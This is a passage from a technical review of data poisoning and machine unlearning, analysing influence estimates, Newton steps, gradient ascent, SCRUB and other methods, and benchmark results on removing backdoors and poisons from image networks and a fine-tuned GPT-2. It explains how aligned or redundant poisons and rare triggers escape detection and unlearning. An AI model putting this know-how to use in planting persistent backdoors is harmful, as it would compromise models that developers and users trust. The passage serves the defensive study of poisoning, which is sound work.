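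Rubinstein and Hopkins tested poisoning on 9,600 pictures of cars and trucks, with 2,048 features each. They added a test image to the training set with the wrong label and trained the model. They then estimated how much removing this poison would change the model's output on the same image, and compared the estimates with the results of full retraining. They repeated this for different images. The rescaled estimates were close to the true changes, while the ordinary ones tended to be too small. This is the same pattern as in the one-poison regression, now with a real dataset and a different loss. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect their method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

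### Many poisons with the same direction

The correction for single points does not work for a backdoor made of many similar poisons. If 250 identical poisons carry the earlier trigger, whose penalty has curvature 0.01, together they set its weight to almost exactly 2. Each has a leverage of only 0.004, because the other 249 would keep the weight almost the same without it. The 250 influence estimates add up to 0.00008, and dividing each by 0.996 barely changes that total. A Newton step for the whole group gives the right answer, 2.

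Each of the 250 rescaled estimates is correct, since removing one poison would change almost nothing, but adding them up is a mistake. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the sum of such estimates stays close to the Newton step if the removed points overlap little in gradient and curvature and there are not too many of them. With the overlap in this example, the guarantee stops at about 124 copies. Aligned poisons, which the previous section showed to be very effective, are therefore the worst case for a method that adds up individual effects.

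Koh and colleagues derive a correction that works for m copies of one point in a linear classifier. It divides the summed influence by 1 minus m times the leverage of one copy. They note that the correction is large when few of the remaining points lie in the direction of the removed ones, which is the case for a rare trigger.

The underestimate is smaller with logistic loss than with squared loss, because a poison's curvature shrinks along with its gradient once the model fits it well. In the trigger example, if the trigger ends up adding 10 to the classifier's output, the summed influence is too low by a factor of about 11, regardless of the number of copies. With squared loss and 250 copies, the factor was about 25,000.

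Influence estimates are much more reliable for groups of ordinary data. Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups for each of five datasets, each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training points. They made most of the groups coherent, for instance by choosing points with similar features or gradients. In logistic regression, the estimated and actual effects had rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, although the estimates were usually too small. Koh and colleagues could not fully explain this pattern, and they constructed artificial cases in which the estimate had the wrong sign. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that if most points have similar leverage, the missing correction multiplies all the estimates by about the same factor and so preserves their order. This condition can fail for poisons, because an attacker can choose points whose leverage differs greatly from that of the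 clean data.

The direction of the error also depends on which model the estimate is made at. An estimate made at the clean model, before the poison is added, is too high instead of too low. For the poison with A = 100, it would predict a shift of 200, when the actual shift is 1.98. Koh and colleagues point out the same reversal for groups of added points. A developer who uses influence functions would therefore tend to overstate a model's vulnerability to poisoning before an attack and understate the damage afterward.

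### What changes in a deep network

Everything so far assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, that it has only one minimum, and that training has reached that minimum. All three assumptions usually fail for deep networks.

An influence estimate predicts the shift that poisons would cause after unlimited training. Training normally stops before then, so the estimate can be too high. In the previous section's example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.001, the poisons had produced only about a tenth of their eventual shift after 1,000 steps, so the estimate for that direction would be about ten times too large. In the same network, the estimate could be much too small in a direction where the poisons supply most of the curvature.

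The loss may also curve downwards in some directions, where dividing by the negative curvature makes the estimate point the wrong way. The common fix is damping, which adds a constant γ to the curvature in every direction. A suitable γ can also partly compensate for unfinished training. In the example with 1,000 steps, γ = 0.01 brings the estimate to within 5% of the true shift. But the right value depends on how long training ran, and damping makes the estimate even smaller where the poisons dominate. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bae and colleagues showing that such fixes make the formula estimate something other than the effect of leaving a point out.

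The Newton step has the opposite problem in networks. Without the poisons' curvature, the remaining curvature can be close to zero in many directions, and dividing by it gives very large steps. Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, using a small image network with 20,728 parameters, trained to recognise ten kinds of clothing. The number of directions with zero or near-zero curvature grew during training, and by the end they made up a large share of the total. They also found curvature concentrated near zero, with some negative values, in Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

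They then removed one whole class of images by Newton's method, using the curvature of the retain set. One version used a pseudo-inverse, which skips directions whose curvature is exactly zero but keeps those where it is tiny. The other used damping with γ = 0.001. Their own method adds a penalty on the cube of the step's length, which amounts to damping that increases with that length.

| Method | Length of the update | Accuracy on the remaining classes |
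|---|---|---|
| Retraining | – | 91.2% |
| Newton, pseudo-inverse | 3,709 | 8.9% |
| Newton, damped | 839 | 10.1% |
| Cubic penalty | 0.36 | 88.7% |
| Cubic penalty, computed on small batches | 0.38 | 90.9% |

The two long updates reduced the network's accuracy to the level of guessing. The figures are averages of three runs, and the lengths of those updates varied widely between runs, but they were thousands of times longer than the cubic methods' updates. The full cubic method took 6,355 seconds, compared with 61 for retraining and 36 for the small-batch cubic method.

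Bui and colleagues tested the removal of random samples and whole classes, not poisons. Short updates may be a drawback for strong poisons, because a method that limits its steps because its estimates are unreliable along flat directions will also be slow to undo a real shift along them. Suppose poisons have moved the parameters by 100 along a direction where the clean curvature is 0.0001. A plain Newton step would move them all the way back. With the penalty constant that Bui and colleagues used for the small network, the first cubic step moves them back by 0.06, and covering 90% of the distance takes over 2,000 steps.

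If the curvature of the clean loss is exactly zero in some direction, no local method can recover the shift in that direction. Retraining on the clean data would leave the parameters at their initial values along it, since no clean example pushes them either way. The gradients and curvature at the trained model contain no information about those initial values.

### Evidence from trained networks

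In an encouraging early result, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between the estimated and actual effects of removing single training points. They used damping and a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which they trained on images of handwritten digits and stopped before it had converged. They measured the actual effects by continuing to train from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. This would have largely preserved any shift along very flat directions, so the test could not detect errors in those directions.

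Later results are mixed. *IMU* (2025) reports that Basu and colleagues found that the accuracy of influence estimates in deep networks depends heavily on depth, width, architecture and regularisation, and that the estimates often fail to predict the effect of retraining. It also says that more recent work has defended the use of these estimates.

Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence rankings on language models by retraining. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then deleted the sentences that contained a given grammatical construction or fact and trained again. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the deleted sentences evidently mattered for those. For each case, they looked at the ten training sentences that the influence function ranked highest. With the largest models, up to 86% of these top-ranked sentences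 contained the construction for phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, the highest figure was 35%. Many of the other sentences were more loosely related, such as one about a boy who hurt his knee, which could support "the boy hurt himself". An ordinary keyword search found the sentences with reflexive pronouns every time.

These results suggest that influence functions detect real signal in language models, though unevenly. They do not show that the estimated sizes are right. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled the gradients to equal length so that a few very long ones would not dominate the ranking. This makes sense for finding relevant text, but it discards the gradient norm, so the scores cannot show how far a poison moved the model.

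*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that standard influence scores often fail to trace an attack on an image classifier back to the poisoned examples. This may be partly because the poisons are redundant. If the attack still works after any one poison is removed, even a perfect estimate of that poison's individual effect would be close to zero.

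## What each unlearning method does to a strong poison

Influence estimates and Newton steps try to calculate how the poison shifted the model's parameters and undo that shift in one update. For deep networks, researchers mostly use methods that need less compute and adjust the poisoned model without calculating the parameters that retraining without the poison would produce. These methods differ in which examples they take gradients from and which parameters they change, and both choices affect how much of a strong poison's shift they can undo.

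### Further training on clean data

The simplest method is to delete the poisons and continue training on the retain set:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L_R(θₜ)

Here L_R is the average loss on the retain set. Pawelczyk and colleagues give the usual reasoning that removing a few examples should move the minimum of the loss only slightly, so a short training run should reach the new minimum. This assumption fails for strong poisons because removing them moves the minimum a long way.

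Take a direction in which the clean loss has curvature λ, and let dₜ be the distance between θₜ and the clean minimum in that direction. Near the minimum, the gradient in that direction is λdₜ, so one step gives

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − ηλdₜ = (1 − ηλ) dₜ

Each step removes the same fraction of what is left. Reducing a shift of size D to a tolerable size τ therefore takes about ln(D/τ) / (ηλ) steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, this gives:

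| Clean curvature λ | Shift left after 1,000 steps | Extra steps if the shift is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically none | 22 |
| 0.1 | 0.004% | 230 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 2,300 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 23,000 |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 230,000 |

The number of steps needed grows with the logarithm of the shift, so a tenfold larger shift adds a fixed number of steps. It is also inversely proportional to the curvature, so a tenfold lower curvature requires ten times as many. A poison is therefore hardest to unlearn when it acts in a direction the clean data barely constrain, where the curvature is low.

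A higher learning rate helps only a little, because gradient descent diverges once the learning rate η times the curvature λ exceeds 2 in any direction. If the steepest direction has a curvature of 10, the learning rate has to stay below 0.2, which at best halves the numbers in the table.

The problem gets worse as the network fits its clean data more confidently. With logistic loss, a clean example's curvature contains the factor ŷ(1 − ŷ) from the leverage formula, which is 0.25 on the decision boundary and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. Confidently fitted clean data therefore contributes little curvature, even in directions where the clean inputs vary a lot.

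A backdoor can also form much faster than clean training removes it. In the linear backdoor model from earlier, 250 poisons among 50,000 examples, with a trigger of strength 3, add a curvature of 0.045 along the trigger. The clean data's variance in that direction adds only 0.0001. At a learning rate of 0.1, the trigger can flip an input's class after about 150 steps. Once the owner deletes the poisons, only the clean curvature remains, and the trigger keeps working for about 69,000 more steps.

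Retraining from scratch involves the same flat directions, but it starts from parameters the poison never moved, so there is no shift to undo.

Pawelczyk and colleagues trained their image network for up to ten more passes through the clean data, using a learning rate of 0.001 with momentum of 0.9, which is roughly equivalent to a rate of 0.01 without momentum. With batches of 128 images, ten passes would take about 3,850 steps. By the formula, this removes at least half of the shift only in directions with a curvature above 0.018. They also used weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero and adds a curvature of 0.0005 in every direction. On its own, weight decay would remove about 2% of a shift.

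Noisy gradient descent adds a random Gaussian vector ξₜ to each gradient:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η (∇L_R(θₜ) + ξₜ)

The noise averages zero, so the expected shift shrinks no faster than it would without noise. But the noise can hide the shift that remains, because an observer cannot reliably tell two models apart if they differ by less than the random spread. With the larger of the two noise levels that Pawelczyk and colleagues used, the spread after 3,850 steps would be about 0.0006 in any one direction, which adds up to a vector of length 2 over the 11 million parameters of a ResNet-18. Such noise could hide a trace spread thinly over many directions, but not a backdoor that depends on a large shift in a few. This would fit their finding that noisy descent left less trace of Gaussian poisons in the image network than any other method they tried.

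### Large shifts and orthogonal shifts

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations for why unlearning fails on poisons. One is that poisons move the parameters so far that no method can bring them back within its computing budget. The other is that the shift is orthogonal to the clean examples, so gradients from clean data cannot correct it.

The evidence for the large shift is the logistic regression mentioned earlier, which compared 384 poisons with 384 random clean images. Distance there is the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights. With 4,096 features and ten classes, there are 40,960 weights, so for a change of a given Euclidean length, this sum can be up to 202 times larger if the change is spread evenly than if it is in one weight. Some of the difference between poisons and clean images could therefore reflect how widely the change is spread. Distance by itself is also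 a weak explanation for why poisons are hard to unlearn, because in a direction with a curvature of 0.1, a tenfold larger shift takes only 230 more steps to undo.

A linear regression experiment tested whether training on clean data moves a poisoned model toward the parameters it would have if retrained without the poisons. It used 10,000 synthetic examples with 1,000 inputs each, plus 1,000 poisons made by gradient cancelling. The first 50 inputs had a variance of 1 and carried all the information about the label, while the other 950 had a variance of 0.0001. The updates from training on clean data were almost orthogonal to the direction from the poisoned parameters to the retrained ones. As a control, the same comparison was made for removing 3,200 clean examples, a number chosen so that removing them would shift the parameters as much as removing the poisons.

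The result fits the curvature calculation, but "orthogonal" is too strong. The 10,000 clean inputs almost certainly span all 1,000 dimensions, so no shift can be orthogonal to all of them. A gradient can still look orthogonal to a shift if most of the shift lies in a direction of low curvature. Suppose a shift has a length of 1 in a direction with curvature 0.0001, and 0.01 in a direction with curvature 1. The gradient's components are then 0.0001 and 0.01, so it points almost entirely in the steep direction, and its cosine similarity with the shift is only 0.02. Clean training reduces the shift's large component, but extremely slowly.

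The test's design also favours the hypothesis. Pawelczyk and colleagues made 95% of the coordinates nearly flat, and the clean examples in the control differed from the rest only in a labelling rule that uses the 50 steep ones. In a real network, further clean training largely repaired the damage from this type of attack. The test shows that poisons can produce a shift that clean gradients hardly correct, but it doesn't show how often this happens in deep networks.

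The two explanations probably have a common cause. A poison gradient moves the parameters furthest in directions where the clean loss has low curvature, and clean training is slowest to move them back in those same directions.

### Gradient ascent on the poisons

If clean gradients are tiny in the poisons' direction, an owner can use the poisons' own gradients instead. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that complete removal requires this. Gradient ascent increases the average loss on the forget set, L_F:

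θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η ∇L_F(θₜ)

The original method stored the parameter updates made during training and subtracted those that involved the forget set. Storing these updates takes too much memory for large models, so later versions start from the trained model and use gradient ascent to increase its loss on the forget set.

Gradient ascent removes a strong poison too slowly at first and then too quickly. With logistic loss, the gradient of a training example is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is its margin. Suppose each ascent step lowers a poison's margin by 0.1/(1 + eᵐ). If the model has fitted the poison with a margin of 10, the first step lowers it by less than 0.000005, and reaching zero takes about 220,000 steps. Going from zero to −10 takes only about 110 more. An owner who raises the learning rate to make the margin fall noticeably will probably overshoot soon afterwards.

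In a linear model with logistic loss, the gradient of a misclassified example levels off, although its loss keeps rising. With squared loss, or in a deep network whose outputs become more sensitive as its weights grow, the gradient can increase without limit. In the earlier one-parameter regression, the strongest poison, with A = 100, pulled the slope from 1 to −0.98. Gradient ascent on this poison's loss, with a learning rate of 0.00001, brings the slope back to 0.92 after 48 steps, close to the original 1, but after another 24 steps the slope is about 18.

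Gradient ascent should raise the loss on each forget-set example only to the value it would have under a retrained model. Nobody knows that value without retraining, and it differs between examples, so the forget set's loss doesn't show when to stop. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call this the "missing targets" problem and credit Hayes and colleagues with identifying it.

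The loss a poison should have after unlearning can vary widely. Suppose a model retrained without the poisons would classify their images correctly with a margin of 8. A mislabelled poison should then have a loss of about 8 after unlearning, and a clean-label poison a loss of 0.0003. The poisoned model may fit both almost perfectly, so their losses before unlearning don't distinguish them.

Examples also reach their targets at different times. A companion article by Georgiev, Park and colleagues shows this for SCRUB, a popular method that uses gradient ascent. SCRUB overshot the targets after reaching them, so no single stopping time suited every example.

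*Attribute-to-Delete* predicts the retrained model's outputs and then trains the existing model to match them. The predictions come from a linear formula fitted to the outputs of many models trained on random subsets of the data. This worked better than other approximate methods on ordinary forget sets, but it could fail on redundant poisons. In the backdoor example, a random half of the data would contain about 125 of the 250 poisons, and the trigger would work as well as with all 250. A formula fitted to such subsets would attribute almost no effect to the poisons.

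*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025), by Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, tests how serious these problems are in practice. The researchers trained small image networks on CIFAR-10, applied ascent with many settings, and compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either hardly changed the model or ruined it. When the forget set was ten random images, some runs seemed to succeed, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time, which the researchers could find only by comparing the results with retrained models.

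The most influential training images were the hardest to unlearn, and no run on them showed any sign of success. This is relevant to strong poisons, though the images were ordinary and not designed to do harm.

### Ascent and descent together

NegGrad+ tries to keep ascent under control by training on the clean data at the same time. It minimises

β · L_R(θ) − (1 − β) · L_F(θ)

where β is between 0 and 1. Pawelczyk and colleagues set β to 0.999. With 750 poisons and 49,250 clean images, each poison then has about a fifteenth of the weight of a clean image, with the opposite sign.

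The retrained model corresponds to a weight of zero for the poisons, so a negative weight overshoots it even if training finds the exact minimum. With strong poisons there may be no minimum. In the one-parameter regression, the clean points contribute a curvature of 100 and the strongest poison contributes 10,000. If each clean point has a weight of 1 and the poison has a weight of −w, the total curvature is 100 − 10,000w. The fitted slope is 1.22 instead of 1 at w = 0.001, and 3 at w = 0.005. Above w = 0.01 the curvature is negative and the slope grows without bound during training, so w = 1/15 would be far too large. For a weaker poison with A = 10, w = 1/15 would give a slope of 1.14. A safe weight therefore depends on how much curvature the poison adds, which the owner may not know.

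Combining descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set can also fail because the two sets have much in common. Suppose a classifier has one feature and all its training examples are identical. Deleting a tenth of them should change nothing. But if the owner minimises the average retain loss minus the average forget loss, the two terms cancel, and the remaining penalty on large weights drives the classifier's weight to zero. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove more generally that, in logistic regression, descent and ascent lead to a point on the opposite side of the original model from the retrained one for a range of forget-set sizes. Every step then leaves the model worse than the original, so stopping early doesn't help.

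Their proofs replace logistic loss with exponential loss, whose gradient keeps growing for misclassified examples, so the proofs may overstate how strongly real models diverge. A setting such as β = 0.999 also makes the cancellation slight. But they also give a small non-linear example in which descent and ascent move the model into a different local minimum, and further training on clean data cannot get it out.

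The effect of gradient ascent on a poison should depend on the poison's label. Ascent on a picture of a cat labelled "chair" pushes the model away from "chair", which agrees with what it learns from clean pictures of cats. If the poison is a clean-label picture of a truck, ascent pushes the model away from "truck", which conflicts with what it learns from the other truck pictures in the training set. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues studied this kind of overlap between the forget and retain sets in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), and all the unlearning methods they tested did worse when the sets overlapped more. They measured overlap by comparing the spread within the sets with the distance between them, using features from the network's second-to-last layer.

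SCRUB, from Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, treats the original model as a teacher and trains a copy of it, the student. Let D(x) be the KL divergence between their outputs on input x, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. SCRUB minimises

α · (average D on the retain set) + γ · L_R − (average D on the forget set)

Training thus pushes the student's outputs toward the teacher's on clean data and away from them on the forget set. Kurmanji and colleagues found that optimising everything at once made the loss oscillate, so they alternate passes over the forget set and the retain set, then finish with extra passes over the retain set.

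The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, so the divergence between them is at its minimum, zero, and has no gradient. The push away from the teacher therefore starts at zero and grows as the models separate, much as in ordinary gradient ascent.

A poisoned teacher creates a further problem because the agreement term pulls the student back towards the poisoned parameters, while L_R pulls it towards the clean minimum. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave the two terms almost equal weights. If the terms also have similar curvature, they balance about halfway between those points, and about half the shift would remain however long training continued, unless the forget-set term removed it.

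Kurmanji and colleagues offer a way to choose when to stop. They save the model after every pass, measure the final model's error on held-out examples of the same kind as the forget set, and go back to the saved model whose error on the forget set is closest to that held-out error. For a backdoor, the owner would need held-out images with the trigger and the attacker's label, which requires knowing the trigger. The procedure also matches only the average error, so it does not solve the problem of examples reaching their targets at different times.

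### Changing only the last layers

CFk and EUk save computation by training only the last k layers of the network. CFk continues training these layers on clean data, while EUk first resets them to random values and then retrains them. Pawelczyk and colleagues used k = 3 for both.

Neither method can change the part of the removal shift in the earlier layers. Whether this matters depends on how those layers respond to the trigger. If the trigger activates a feature that clean images never activate, EUk breaks the link between that feature and the attacker's label. CFk would leave the link almost intact, since clean images provide no gradient to change it. But poisoning may have taught the early layers to respond to the trigger as they do to a truck. The new last layers will then learn from clean data to associate this feature with the label "truck", and the backdoor will work again without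 any poison in the data. Against indiscriminate poisons, which can damage the features themselves, both methods left the network less accurate than the poisoned model they started from.

The curvature calculation suggests a different choice of layers. Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning*, argue that parameters with low curvature are the hardest to change during unlearning and should have priority. They flipped training labels and then corrected the model with a single gradient step on one layer. In a small network for handwritten digits, updating the layer with the lowest average curvature helped more than updating any of the other three. On CIFAR-10 with 2,500 randomly flipped labels, their method reached 86.7% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for updating the last layer and 84.0% for training the whole network further on clean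 data.

This modestly supports the idea. The single step used the corrected labels, which further training on the retain set did not have. The paper is also inconsistent, since its abstract and part of its set-up recommend the parameters with the highest curvature. The curvature of individual parameters can also mislead. For example, if a model's output is a + b, each parameter has substantial curvature, but raising a and lowering b by the same amount does not change the output.

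### Damping the weights that matter to the poisons

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) makes no gradient steps. It computes an importance score for every parameter, based on the squared gradients of the loss, once for the forget set and once for a comparison set. If a parameter's score for the forget set is more than α times its comparison score, SSD multiplies the parameter by

min(λ · comparison score / forget-set score, 1)

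where λ is now a setting of the method and not a curvature. A parameter that matters mostly to the forget set ends up close to zero.

SSD suits a backdoor that depends on a few dedicated weights, because the retrained values of those weights may well be near zero. It also avoids the slow start of gradient ascent, because a small forget-set gradient can still be large relative to the clean gradients for the same weight. But SSD moves weights towards zero rather than towards their retrained values, so it does damage wherever a weight also matters for clean data. It also evaluates each weight separately. A shift of length 1 spread evenly over 10,000 weights changes each by only 0.01, so possibly none would stand out.

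This may explain why SSD's results are mixed. It has partly removed simple patch triggers, even when the owner had found only some of the poisons. But Pawelczyk and colleagues tried many SSD settings against Gaussian poisons, whose noise covers the whole image, and none worked. They attribute the difference to their attacks being more adversarial.

### The dispute over memorised examples

Two studies seem to disagree about whether memorisation makes examples harder to unlearn. Zhao and colleagues say that it does. They define an example's memorisation score as the probability that a model classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the same probability when training leaves it out. They then unlearned sets of 3,000 images with low, medium or high scores and rated the result by

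(1 − Δ_forget) · (1 − Δ_retain) · (1 − Δ_test)

where each Δ is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model on that set of images. Most methods got lower ratings for more memorised images.

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, conclude the opposite. They analyse combined ascent and descent near the trained model's minimum and find that whether the parameters stay there or escape depends on "coherence". This is roughly how much different examples produce curvature in the same directions. Memorised noise differs from one example to the next, so its coherence is low and the model leaves the minimum more easily.

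To test this on CIFAR-10, they added three strengths of noise to the images, assuming that more noise forces more memorisation. They then ran ascent and descent on a ResNet-18. After 400 steps, the average loss on the forget set was 1.4 with the weakest noise, 2.4 with the medium noise and 5.5 with the strongest. The results varied widely between runs, and the two weaker levels were hard to tell apart for most of the experiment.

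Zhao and colleagues measure how close the model gets to a retrained one, whereas Chang and Khanna measure how readily it leaves its old minimum, without comparing it to a retrained model. Their findings can both be true, because the model may start to forget a memorised example quickly but need to change more before it matches a retrained one. When an example has a memorisation score of zero, the model needs almost no change to forget it, so a method that does nothing scores well on Zhao and colleagues' measure, but Chang and Khanna would count it as a failure to unlearn.

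The two standards can rank the same models in opposite orders. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so a loss of 5.5 means the model had become confidently wrong about the forget set. A retrained model would very probably do better than guessing on such images. Compared with a retrained model, the model that Chang and Khanna found easiest to unlearn had overshot the most.

Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that methods that train the model on wrong labels for the forget set did better on highly memorised images than on others. These methods cause many errors on any forget set, and for memorised images, a model retrained without them also makes many errors.

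The theoretical link between memorisation and escape is also weaker than the headline suggests. Chang and Khanna derive upper bounds for the quantities that make up coherence, and the ratio of these bounds differs by at most a factor of two between data that are almost all noise and data that are almost all signal. Different upper bounds do not prove that coherence differs. Their analysis also assumes that every training example has a zero gradient at the minimum, which is false for a poison that the model has only partly fitted.

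Neither result applies straightforwardly to a backdoor. A backdoor's poisons are redundant, so each has a memorisation score near zero. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, that score would class each poison as easy to unlearn, but removing all of them requires a large change to the model. In Chang and Khanna's terms, the poisons are coherent because they share a trigger, so they should be hard for the model to forget.

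## Experiments on removing poisons that are fully known

Unlearning should be easiest when the model's owner has found every poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this case with the eight methods from the previous section, and no method removed every kind of poison. Several other studies report near-complete removal of backdoors, including two that used the same network and images as Pawelczyk and colleagues.

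### The benchmark

Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data). They also fine-tuned the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a pretrained language model, for 10 epochs to classify film reviews from IMDb as positive or negative. Each unlearning method received the full list of poisons and was limited to 10% of the original computation, or ten epochs for the image network and one for GPT-2. In the main experiments, the poisons made up about 1.5% of the training data.

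The measure of success depends on the attack. For indiscriminate poisons it is test accuracy. For targeted and backdoor poisons it is the share of the attacker's chosen cases that still get the wrong output, and for Gaussian poisons it is a statistical trace of the noise.

### Damage that clean training repairs

Further training on clean data worked well against indiscriminate poisons. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Retraining reached 89.24%.

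| Poisons | Poisoned network | Clean training, 2 epochs | Clean training, 10 epochs | SCRUB, 10 epochs | EUk, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.67 | 83.67 | 87.71 | 85.48 | 49.90 |
| 1,000 | 77.20 | 84.34 | 87.57 | 85.45 | 50.65 |
| 1,250 | 69.62 | 83.48 | 86.69 | 84.15 | 43.26 |

The three poisoned networks started 12 points apart in accuracy but were within a point of one another after two epochs of clean training. After ten epochs they had regained 80%, 86% and 87% of the accuracy they had lost. The last two points or so came back slowly, as the curvature calculation in the previous section would predict.

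How gradient cancelling works also helps explain the quick recovery. Once the owner deletes the poisons, nothing opposes the clean gradient, and it immediately pushes the network away from the bad parameters.

Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced accuracy to 10%, the rate of random guessing among ten classes. The paper's table also lists noisy descent at 10%, although its caption names only the other two methods. SCRUB regained between half and three quarters of the lost accuracy, according to the figures of Pawelczyk and colleagues, although they write that it failed completely against these poisons. It hardly improved after the fourth epoch, perhaps because it keeps pulling the network towards its poisoned teacher.

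The retraining figure may also understate what a full run would achieve, because it rises with the number of epochs, from 87.04% at two to 89.24% at ten. In the Gaussian experiments, retrained networks reached about 90%.

### Attacks that clean training leaves in place

The same clean training did little against targeted poisons, even though the network's accuracy stayed close to that of a retrained one. Pawelczyk and colleagues made these poisons by gradient matching, which leaves general accuracy intact. The loss on clean data is therefore already close to its minimum, and its gradient barely changes the network's weights.

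CFk and EUk, which train only the last layers, also left the attack largely in place. Gradient ascent removed part of it, but accuracy fell by well over 10 points. This evidence is limited because the attack itself failed on 71 of 100 randomly chosen target images, leaving only 29 on which unlearning could be tested.

For GPT-2, the poisoned reviews ended with the trigger word "Disney" instead of the sentiment. None of the six methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues report for this attack, including one epoch of clean training, removed the poison's effect.

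Clean training would struggle here because the 355 poisons were the only training reviews that mentioned Disney, so once the owner had deleted them, no review with the trigger was left. This is the case discussed earlier, in which clean data offer no resistance along the trigger. That doesn't hold completely in a language model, because clean reviews still teach the model to answer with a sentiment, and some of that could carry over to reviews that mention Disney, but one epoch of clean training was evidently not enough to remove the poisons' effect this way.

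The EUk result shows how a success measure can mislead. After EUk reset and retrained the last three layers of GPT-2, the model had zero accuracy and a recorded poison success of 100%. The 100% probably reflects a model that could no longer produce a valid answer rather than an intact backdoor. Pawelczyk and colleagues also suspect that the reset ruined the model's ability to generate text.

### The Gaussian poison test

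Pawelczyk and colleagues introduced Gaussian poisons as a measuring instrument. An auditor plants them before training and checks for them after unlearning:

1. The auditor picks some training examples, adds random noise ξ to each input, and stores both the noise and the clean original. Each number in ξ comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation ε.
2. The owner trains the model on the altered data and then runs an unlearning method on the altered examples.
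3. For each clean original, the auditor computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input. For an image, this shows how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly.
4. The auditor computes the normalised inner product I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖).
5. The auditor repeats the last step with fresh noise that the model has never seen, and compares the two sets of scores.

If ξ has never influenced the model, then g and ξ are independent, and the score I follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This holds for any network, so the auditor knows in advance which scores to expect from perfect unlearning. If the model did train on the noisy image, its loss should tend to fall slightly in the direction of the noise, which makes the average score negative.

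In one run with 750 poisons, the average score was −0.346 before unlearning, compared with 0.013 for fresh noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a score of −0.346 corresponds to a cosine similarity of only about −0.006 between the gradient and the noise. This trace is too small to detect in a single image, but the average of 750 independent scores has a standard error of about 0.037, so chance is not a credible explanation. After noisy descent, the average was −0.234, which is two thirds of its original size and still more than six standard errors from zero.

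Pawelczyk and colleagues mostly report a different figure. They set a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise vectors and count how many of the real poisons it flags. The results for the image network with 750 poisons were:

| Method | Test accuracy | Poisons flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 2.8% |
| Clean training | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| CFk | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| EUk | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% |
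| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Noisy descent | 87.3% | 1.5% |
| Retraining | 89.9% | 1.0% |

The percentages are small because the test is weak for any single poison. 2.8% of 750 poisons is 21, and that number would vary by four or five between runs by chance alone. Averaging over eight runs reduces the uncertainty to about 0.2 percentage points, so clean training, CFk and EUk had no clear effect. Noisy descent did best, but it lowered accuracy by two to three points.

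The trace was fainter in GPT-2, so Pawelczyk and colleagues used a looser cutoff that flags 10% of fresh noise. With 2.5% of the data poisoned, the test flagged 14.3% of the poisons before unlearning and 14.4% after clean training. Four fifths of the way through the epoch, noisy descent had lowered this to 12.5%, with accuracy at 88.2%. By the end, the test flagged 11.0%, but accuracy had fallen to 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for retraining. Much of the apparent unlearning therefore came with the loss of accuracy.

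If the test finds a trace of the poisons, the method failed to match retraining, which matters for privacy and as a warning about the method. It doesn't establish that the poisons still cause harm, because a model could keep this trace and still have lost a backdoor completely. An owner also can't apply the test to an attacker's poisons, because it requires the stored noise.

### Why membership inference misses the trace

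Researchers usually check unlearning with membership inference, which predicts whether an example was in the training data. The standard version computes the model's loss on the example and classifies it as a member if the loss is low. If unlearning has worked, the test should do no better than chance on the forget set.

Most of the methods passed this test. However, at low false-alarm rates, the test was no better than chance at detecting the poisons even in the network before unlearning, so it could not detect a failure to remove them.

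Low loss is poor evidence of membership because a good network has a low loss on most ordinary pictures, whether or not it has trained on them. The Gaussian test checks for 3,072 random numbers that could hardly have left a trace in the model except through training. More powerful membership tests exist, but they train hundreds of extra models to estimate how each example's loss depends on membership. The Gaussian test requires a single training run, and its calculations take about half a minute for the ResNet-18. The comparison therefore shows that the simple loss-based test is inadequate, but not that the more powerful tests would also miss the trace.

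Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, give another reason for caution, which is that the measured success of unlearning can depend heavily on the test used. They removed 1,000 images of one class from a ResNet-18 and ran five membership tests, each based on a different feature of the network's output. For the same retrained network, the share of deleted images that the tests classified as unseen ranged from 6.6% to 100%. One unlearning method, SalUn, scored 0% on the test based on correct answers and 99.3% on the test based on confidence.

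### Backdoors removed from CLIP

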